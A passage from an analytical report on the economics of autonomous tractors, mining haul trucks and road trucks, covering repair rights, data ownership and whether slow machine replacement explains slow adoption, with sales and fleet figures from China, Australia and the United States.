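Paying for use instead of owning can shorten the replacement cycle if the machine works more hours each year. The $300,000 tractor in the earlier example lasted 20 years at 500 hours a year, or 10,000 hours. At 1,000 hours a year it wears out in ten years, and its replacement comes with newer autonomy.

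But farm work is seasonal. Suppose ten farms each need 100 hours of tillage within the same three weeks. Even at 18 hours a day, one tractor can do only 378 hours, so the contractor needs three, and each works 333 hours a year. They would take 30 years to reach 10,000 hours, so the contractor might replace them no sooner than farmers do. If it kept them for 20 years, each would cost $72 an hour to own. With fuel, repairs and supervision, the total would be about $101 an hour, and the contractor would lose money at a price of $100. To avoid that, it has to find other work for the tractors or follow the season across several states, as contract harvesters do. Robotaxis and road trucks can work all year, so their fleet owners have a better chance of using each machine for more hours a year and replacing it sooner.

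Hired services also widen the gap between the share of farms that use autonomy and the share of tractors that are autonomous, because one contractor's tractor can serve several farms. Those farms' old tractors stay in the stock until their owners sell or scrap them.

### Dealers and technicians

Autonomy makes a quick repair more valuable. Pottinger, the Kentucky farmer who plants without a driver, would lose about 300 acres of planting during a two-day wait for a technician, compared with 170 if he drove the same planter himself for ten hours a day. An owner who bought a small machine because it could run day and night has no spare capacity to catch up.

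Dealers worry more about finding and keeping technicians than about being replaced. In the Farm Equipment survey, which is undated and probably a few years old, more than 80 per cent of dealers were concerned about finding and keeping technicians who understood autonomous equipment, while about 43 per cent were concerned that autonomy would bring new ways of selling machinery. Most expected to need more capital, typically 20 to 50 per cent more, and some asked how they would provide service around the clock. Deere also warns in its annual report that a shortage of specialised technicians could overload its dealers.

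Nearly 60 per cent of the dealers thought their customers were likely to be interested in autonomous machinery, and about 45 per cent expected it to reach 15 per cent of their local market within ten years. Interested customers may not buy, however, and one dealer who was excited about autonomy had not heard any customer mention it. Still, dealers who know their customers and have trucks and parts nearby could earn money by servicing other companies' autonomous machines. A start-up without dealers has to build its own service network or pay someone else to provide one.

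### Who may repair the machine

Over the past two decades, tractors have come to depend on electronic control units, which only software can diagnose or reprogram. The FTC, the American competition regulator, and five states sued Deere in January 2025 for giving its full repair software only to authorised dealers. Paul, Weiss' *FTC Settles Right to Repair Monopolization Case Against Deere* recounts their claim that this raised repair costs, delayed repairs during planting and harvest, and steered parts sales to Deere's dealers. The complaint said parts made up a substantial share of Deere's operating profit, and cited internal documents suggesting that Deere saw the restrictions as a way to grow its parts business.

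Deere argued that it couldn't monopolise repairs because its dealers carried them out. In June 2025 the judge let the case proceed, since Deere profited from the parts and decided who got the software. He also noted that farmers buying a tractor may not foresee what repairs will cost over its life. Buyers of autonomy have the same problem, because the break-even wage depends on repair bills that only the supplier can estimate.

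Deere settled with the regulators on 8 July 2026 without admitting or denying the allegations. It must offer owners and independent mechanics the same repair tools as its dealers on "fair and reasonable" terms. Farm Policy News' *FTC Settlement Secures Right to Repair for Farmers* (2026) reports that strict oversight will last ten years and that Deere's dealers may not retaliate against farmers who do their own repairs. New tools must reach independent mechanics once more than half of Deere's American dealer locations have them. A farmer with a new autonomous system may therefore depend on the dealer in its first months, when faults are likely to be most common. The list of tools includes calibration and reprogramming, so it should cover an autonomy kit's control units. A court may still have to decide which changes to a safety system count as repair.

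Farmers who had paid Deere dealers for repairs since 2018 sued separately, and Farm Policy News' *Deere Settles Class Action Right-to-Repair Lawsuit* (2026) reports that Deere agreed in April to put $99 million into a fund for them. Tsai (2026), in *John Deere Right-to-Repair Settlement*, quotes an estimate that this would return between 26 and 53 per cent of what they had overpaid. That implies overcharges of roughly $190 million to $380 million over eight years. Even the higher figure, averaged over those years, is about 1 per cent of the $4.86 billion profit that Deere (2026) reported for the 2026 financial year. This comparison understates what Deere had to protect because it leaves out the profit on parts.

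The National Farmers Union says the agreement gives farmers what they should have had all along, and wants a permanent national law that covers every make. Deere says it always aimed to help customers keep their machines running, and that the agreement preserves its ability to support safety and innovation. Safety is a stronger reason to limit repairs to dealers for an autonomous tractor than for an ordinary one, because a badly aligned camera could miss a person. But dealers' technicians can also make mistakes, and a rule that anyone who repairs the system must run the same test afterwards would deal with the danger without giving dealers all the work.

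Access to the tools may change less than either side expects. Wired, quoted by Tsai, reported in September 2026 that Deere's repair service for owners had about a thousand daily users a year after its launch. That is a tiny share of the farms that have a tractor, though few owners need to diagnose a fault on any given day. Some farmers avoid the issue by buying simpler machines. According to Daily, Ursa Ag, a Canadian company that makes tractors without digital technology, had sold out through October when its founder spoke to the publication in June.

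### Who controls the data

An autonomous machine records its route, its stops and its camera images. According to its annual report, Deere uses data from its online farm-management system to support customers and to develop machine learning and subscription products. From 2027 its camera-equipped sprayers will be able to send weed maps and counts of young corn plants to the farmer's account at no extra cost.

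In 2014 the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest farmers' organisation, and several technology companies agreed on principles under which farmers own the data their farms produce. But owning the data is little help if another company's system can't read it. A farmer who has mapped every field and obstacle in one supplier's system may have to start again with the next, which offsets some of the savings from buying a cheaper kit.

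Makers reply that they need data from many farms to make the machines safe, because a camera on one farm may never record an obstacle that causes trouble elsewhere. Precision Farming Dealer calls this data the hidden asset of autonomy, and says that many established makers have yet to collect it, while start-ups do so from the first day. The two positions are compatible if a farmer has the right to move maps and work records to another supplier while the first keeps the images it needs for training. Without that right, a farmer who hires a contractor instead of buying may be worst off, because the contractor's system holds the maps and the farmer has neither the machine nor the records.

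## Does the replacement cycle set the pace? Mines, road trucks and farms compared

High fees, repair restrictions and data that won't transfer can all slow autonomy, and none of them depends on how old the machines are. The common explanation for slow adoption does depend on age. Written out, it has four premises:

1. Heavy machines last a long time.
2. An owner can get autonomy only by buying a new machine.
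3. Owners do not replace a working machine early in order to get it.
4. Buyers of new machines choose autonomy once it is on sale.

The conclusion is that autonomy spreads at the rate at which owners replace their machines, and no faster.

If the first three premises are true, the autonomous share of the installed stock cannot rise faster than the replacement rate, but it could rise much more slowly. The claim that replacement is the reason adoption is slow also depends on the fourth premise. People who blame slow adoption on the long life of tractors usually defend the first premise, which is the easiest to defend, and take the fourth for granted.

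Chaturvedy, the venture investor, comes close to making this argument. He writes that the big efficiency gains from industrial AI "will only fully materialize as CapEx cycles renew" (CapEx is capital expenditure). But "fully" implies that some gains can come sooner. He also describes software updates as a way to improve vehicles already on the road without replacing them, and the start-ups he praises sell AI to existing factories. So he holds the second premise only for the gains that need a site designed around AI from the start.

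Qasar Younis, chief executive of the software company Applied Intuition, expects faster change. In an interview with Rachitsky (2026), *The real AI revolution isn’t software. It’s farms, mines, and trucks*, he said he expects AI's main impact in the next five to ten years to come in farming, mining, construction and trucking. He said engineers had spent 50 or 60 years developing the machines that move dirt, so autonomy means "just putting a little bit of intelligence into it". He could mean adding a computer to a truck that a mine already owns, which would contradict the second premise, or building one into a new truck of an old design, which would not. Applied Intuition's best-known customers are manufacturers, so he may mostly mean new trucks.

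### A test on new sales

Let s be the autonomous share of this year's sales and S the autonomous share of the installed stock. The share of the stock that is not autonomous can then be split in two:

1 − S = (1 − s) + (s − S)

The first bracket is the share of current buyers who still choose a machine without autonomy. The second is the gap between autonomy's share of sales and its share of machines in use, which exists because older machines have not yet been replaced. Replacement therefore accounts for (s − S) / (1 − S) of the shortfall.

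Car safety features show how slow vehicle replacement can delay the spread of a technology. In 2023 rear cameras were standard on 98 per cent of new American models, but only 57 per cent of registered vehicles had one. Old cars accounted for 41 of the 43 percentage points separating rear cameras from full adoption, or 95 per cent of the shortfall. They accounted for 69 per cent of the shortfall for automatic emergency braking and 19 per cent for lane centring, which was standard on few new models. These results are approximate because they compare percentages of models with percentages of vehicles.

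If slow replacement holds back autonomous machines, they should, like rear cameras, be much more common in new sales than among machines in use. If they are rare in both, the age of the machines in use explains little of the delay.

The test can understate demand for autonomy. Some owners who want it may buy nothing this year because they expect a better version soon, which raises the proportion of buyers who don't care about it. Others buy an autonomy-ready machine and add the rest later. And if manufacturers can't yet supply autonomous models, a low share of sales doesn't show what buyers would choose. There is also a bias toward overstating demand, because buyers of new machines tend to be large owners with many hours of work, who have more to gain from autonomy than the average owner.

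### Mines outside China

Driverless haul trucks have been on sale longest and are the easiest to count. GlobalData, a research company, counted them in 2024, 2025 and 2026. The figures for the first two years come from Mining Technology, a trade publication, and those for 2026 from GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026).

| Autonomous haul trucks | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
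|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| World | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

The 2026 count includes trucks that are ready for autonomy but may still have drivers. Even so, the number grew much faster than analysts expected. In 2025 they forecast close to 5,000 trucks by the end of 2030. Singh repeated that forecast in December 2026, five months after GlobalData's own count had exceeded it.

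Nearly all the growth in autonomous trucks came from China. Elsewhere their number rose by 15 per cent in the first year and 6 per cent in the second, which is slow for a technology that mines have been able to buy since 2008.

The share of the world's haul trucks this represents is harder to estimate. *Accelerating the electrification of heavy vehicles* (2026), by ABB, which sells electric drive systems to mines, puts the world's haul trucks at 28,000. That would make a fifth of them autonomous. But Albert Hu, chief executive of the Chinese supplier CiDi, says about 10 per cent of China's mining trucks are driverless. If GlobalData's 3,843 trucks are a tenth of the Chinese fleet, China alone has about 38,000. ABB's figure probably leaves out the smaller trucks that many Chinese mines use. Together, the two fleets total about 66,000 trucks, of which roughly 9 per cent are autonomous.

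The same figures give a rough estimate of the autonomous share of truck purchases outside China. If 28,000 trucks each last 12 years, as assumed earlier for a truck that works 5,000 hours a year, mines buy about 2,300 a year. The number of autonomous trucks outside China rose by 224 in one year and 99 in the next, and mines would also have bought up to 145 a year to replace worn-out autonomous trucks. On these assumptions, autonomous trucks made up at most 15 per cent of purchases in the first year and about 10 per cent in the second, so at least five in six of the trucks bought still had drivers.

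If haul trucks last 12 years, mines had replaced every truck they owned in 2008 by 2020. Had buyers chosen autonomy whenever they needed a new truck, most of the world's haul trucks would have been driverless by then. According to *Adoption of autonomous mining equipment rapidly growing at sites* (Robarts, 2025), less than 1 per cent of key mining equipment was autonomous, ready for autonomy or remotely operated in 2020, rising to 4.2 per cent by late 2025. Both figures include drills and underground machines as well as haul trucks. Robarts attributes the slow start to high capital costs, poor connectivity, the difficulty of linking new systems to old ones, and uncertain returns, especially at smaller mines, and doesn't mention the age of the trucks.

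Where the returns were clear, adoption was nearly complete. Nordqvist reports that about 90 per cent of Rio Tinto's haul trucks at its iron ore mines in Western Australia are autonomous. These are large mines with expensive labour, and the company supervises the trucks from Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away. Ten mines, seven in China and three in Australia, have 30 per cent of all the equipment in Robarts's count of almost 300 mines.

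### China's new trucks

Driverless trucks rose from 1.1 per cent of Chinese mining-truck sales in 2021 to 16.1 per cent in 2025, according to Soochow Securities research cited in iTiger's *Leading Autonomous Mining Vehicle Firm EACON Nears Hong Kong IPO*. If Hu is right that a tenth of the trucks in use are driverless, the slow replacement of old trucks explains about 7 per cent of the gap between that share and a fully driverless fleet. If the true share is 5 per cent, it explains about 12 per cent. Most buyers in China still choose trucks with drivers, although their share is falling fast.

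Two suppliers, CiDi and EACON, dominate the growth. CiDi had delivered 414 "trucks and/or standalone autonomous truck systems" by June 2025, according to ACN Newswire. Gonzalez (2026), in *CiDi reports 1,900 autonomous mining trucks shipped as deployment scales*, gives more than 1,900 by August 2026. EACON, the larger of the two, had 2,580 trucks at work at the end of 2025, according to J-Stories. Edstrom (2026), in *Battery Electric Use Of China Autonomous Truck Solution Soar*, reports about 3,500 installations by September 2026.

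The two companies' totals add up to about 5,400 trucks, far more than the 3,843 that GlobalData counted in China in July. The dates differ by a month or two, both companies have a few trucks abroad, some shipped trucks may not be running yet, and GlobalData may have missed some. Still, the suppliers' figures seem to reflect trucks in use. EACON's trucks moved 308 million cubic metres of material in 2025, ten times as much as in 2023, while the number of trucks grew about eightfold.

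Most of the trucks were probably new. About 42 per cent of EACON's installations are on battery-electric trucks and 41 per cent on diesel-electric hybrids, while conventional trucks make up less than 1 per cent. Edstrom doesn't describe the rest. Mines began buying electric and hybrid trucks in large numbers only recently, so few of these can have been old. Truck makers supplying Chinese mines also did most of the installations. Skillings also reports an agreement for 800 autonomous battery-electric trucks from the truck maker Tonly for use in Xinjiang. The split between new and old trucks is unknown for CiDi, since its count mixes whole trucks with systems for other companies' trucks.

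Chinese mines got autonomy with new trucks because they were buying new trucks anyway. EACON could have converted old ones instead. In January 2026 it announced that a used Komatsu truck with about 20,000 hours on it had begun driving without a safety driver at an Australian gold mine (EACON, 2026). If such a truck lasts 60,000 hours, this one had two-thirds of its life left. By June the mine's owner was running six.

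### Why China moved faster

Chinese mines seem to replace their trucks every four to seven years, compared with the 12 years assumed for the largest haul trucks. GlobalData's count of autonomous trucks in China rose by 1,753 in the year to July 2026. If that was 16 per cent of truck sales, mines bought nearly 11,000 trucks that year, enough to replace a fleet of 38,000 in about three and a half years. This estimate combines three sources that measure slightly different things, and it is too short if the fleet is growing. EACON writes off its own trucks over about seven years.

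The trucks are also cheap. EACON has sold driverless ones for 1.4 to 2.4 million yuan each, or roughly $200,000 to $350,000. They carry much less than the 290-tonne trucks in Nevada, so a mine needs more trucks, and without autonomy more drivers, to move the same amount of rock. Labour is therefore a larger share of the cost per tonne, and autonomy can pay even where wages are well below Australia's. Higher output cannot have been the main attraction, because CiDi's trucks work at only 104 per cent of the efficiency of trucks with drivers, according to a 2022 certificate cited by Francis (2026) in *CiDi Eyes Overseas Expansion for Autonomous Mining*.

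Most of the saving must come from wages, so it matters how many trucks one person can supervise. Hu says that one person can monitor about 100. That leaves an average of at most 36 seconds of attention per truck each hour, compared with the six minutes assumed earlier. Other staff presumably deal with trucks that stop in the pit, so the saving is smaller than his ratio implies.

Electric trucks gave mines a second reason to buy new trucks. A mine replacing diesel trucks to save fuel can add autonomy to the order, and the two technologies work better together. At the Zhundong coal mine, EACON's system shares 28 charging points among 120 battery-electric trucks and schedules their charging so that the loaders do not sit idle. The company's battery-electric installations rose from 800 to more than 1,500 between March and September 2026.

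Mines also didn't have to convert a whole site at once. At one mine, CiDi runs 56 driverless trucks alongside about 500 with drivers. When both kinds can share the roads, a mine can replace its trucks one by one as they wear out, without rebuilding its traffic system all at once.

Suppliers took on much of the risk in the early years. In 2022 EACON owned every driverless truck it had in service and charged mines by the cubic metre. Once the mines trusted the system, more of them bought their own trucks, and by September 2025 customers owned 1,143 of the 2,020 trucks. The arrangement has been expensive for EACON. It lost 442 million yuan on revenue of 921 million in the first nine months of 2025, and wrote down 190 older trucks by 118 million yuan when it decided to sell them. A mine that had bought those trucks would have borne that loss. Investors therefore paid for some of China's speed,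 and prices may have to rise before the suppliers can make a profit.

Safety rules probably played a limited part in the growth. Francis reports tighter scrutiny of mines in Shanxi and Inner Mongolia after a gas explosion killed 82 coal miners in Shanxi in May 2026, but most of the growth came earlier.

### Road trucks

Too few driverless trucks run on highways for anyone to count them regularly. IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* mentions only the "first early commercial deployments" in the United States and China. Aurora's first driverless runs were between Dallas and Houston, and Kodiak chose the same route for its planned service.

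Aurora had about $2 million in revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and it charges a little over $2 a mile. That works out to just under a million miles, about what 18 trucks would drive in a quarter at the pace Aurora reports for its fleet. Some of those miles may have been driven with a person on board, so the number of trucks running without one was probably lower.

American companies buy about 200,000 of the heaviest trucks in a normal year. Even if Aurora reaches its target of 200 trucks by the end of 2026 and buys them all that year, they would make up about one in a thousand of the year's sales. Carriers can choose autonomy for almost none of their purchases, because manufacturers don't yet sell driverless trucks in quantity. The replacement cycle therefore isn't what limits adoption now, but these figures don't show whether carriers would buy driverless trucks if they were widely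 available.

In Xinhua's *From test grounds to worksites, China scales up real-world deployment* (2026), Bao Weidong, an engineering manager at the Chinese truck maker Shaanxi Automobile, says that intelligent trucks work commercially in two settings. On highways, a driver sits in the cab with an assistance system, while in ports, mines and logistics parks the trucks run by themselves. Buyers in both settings are getting new trucks, so the age of the trucks cannot explain why those on highways still need drivers. The settings differ in the surrounding traffic, the rules, and what happens if a truck stops in the wrong place.

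### Farms

No manufacturer publishes its sales of autonomous tractors or kits, but autonomous tractors probably made up less than 1 per cent of American sales of tractors of 100 horsepower or more in 2025. Buyers took 20,191 of these tractors that year, so 1 per cent would have been about 200. Deere, the largest maker, had only a few kits for its dealers. Matching the driverless share of Chinese mining-truck sales would have required about 3,250 autonomous tractors.

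Farms also allow a more direct test, because some owners can add autonomy without replacing their tractors. American farms have roughly 175,000 large tractors built since mid-2020, and autonomy kits fit some of them. If the age of the machines were the main obstacle, the owners of those tractors should be the first to buy kits. Kits were too scarce in 2025 for low sales to prove much. Slow sales in 2026 and 2027, after Deere's planned full launch, would be the first good evidence that the main obstacle is something other than age.

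In the Indiana study, autonomy at the likely fees didn't pay for a farm that could hire drivers, even though the model left out the cost of replacing machines early. This suggests that autonomy wouldn't pay for such a farm whether its tractor was new or 30 years old.

### Which premises hold where

| Premise | Mines | Road trucks | Farms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Machines last a long time | About 12 years for the largest trucks, perhaps 4 to 7 in China | Large carriers sell after a few years, but later owners run the trucks for many more | Yes, roughly 30 to 40 years |
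| 2. Autonomy comes only with a new machine | No, though most Chinese mines got it that way | Mostly yes | No for recent tractors, yes for most old ones |
| 3. Owners won't replace early | Unclear | Unknown until autonomous trucks are on general sale | Yes at present prices |
| 4. Buyers of new machines choose autonomy | Yes at a few large operators, no at most others | Few can | Not so far |

The argument works only if all four premises hold in the same industry, and so far they don't all hold in any of these three. Farms fit the first and third premises best, but the fourth fails there. The second premise is strongest in road freight, but it would delay large carriers by only a few years.

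The Roy Hill mine is a clear counterexample to the second premise, because it made 78 trucks driverless without buying new ones. A conversion costing perhaps $1 million a truck could fairly be called an investment cycle of its own, but its timing depends on when autonomy becomes profitable, not on when the trucks wear out.

The third premise is about prices, because the farmer in the earlier example would have scrapped a working tractor at once if an autonomous one had been cheap enough.

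### Will replacement matter later?

A defender of the ownership-cycle argument can accept all these results and reply that the test comes too early. On this view, the tightest limit on adoption sets the pace, and today that is price or a machine's inability to do the whole job. Once manufacturers solve those problems, buyers will choose autonomy, and the age of existing machines will become the limit. Automatic emergency braking would have failed the new-sales test in its first years, when only a few luxury models had it, but by 2023 most of the cars still without it were old.

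The argument that slow replacement will delay autonomy in the future is strongest for farms. A large tractor sold without autonomy today may still be working in the 2050s. If autonomy became profitable in 2035 and every large tractor sold from then on had it, it would take until about 2056 for half the stock to be autonomous at the current replacement rate. Today's sales figures don't contradict this, since it concerns a period that has not begun.

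But retrofit kits weaken the effect of the replacement cycle. By 2035, tractors built since 2014 will make up about half the stock of large tractors. If kit makers support most of those models, half the stock could become autonomous within a few years of autonomy becoming profitable. The tractors that would have to wait for replacement are mostly old ones with mechanical controls, on farms that use them so few hours a year that autonomy would save little.

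Chaturvedy's version of the argument holds up better because some gains need a different machine, such as a group of small robots in place of one large tractor, or a haul truck without a cab. A kit can't turn an old machine into one of these. If most of the benefit turns out to come from such machines, the replacement cycle will delay it even after kits have spread.

China should be the first place to show whether the reply is right. Frost & Sullivan, a consultancy, predicts that by 2030 driverless trucks will make up more than 50 per cent of Chinese mining-truck sales and more than 40 per cent of the trucks in use, according to iTiger. At exactly 50 and 40 per cent, replacement would account for 17 per cent of the shortfall, up from about 7 per cent now. The reply predicts a rise, but this one is small because the forecast puts the share in use close to the share of sales. If the driverless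 share of sales climbed steadily from 16 to 50 per cent, the share in use could reach 40 per cent by 2030 only if trucks lasted about four years or mines also converted old ones. If trucks lasted seven years and none were converted, it would be just under 30 per cent.
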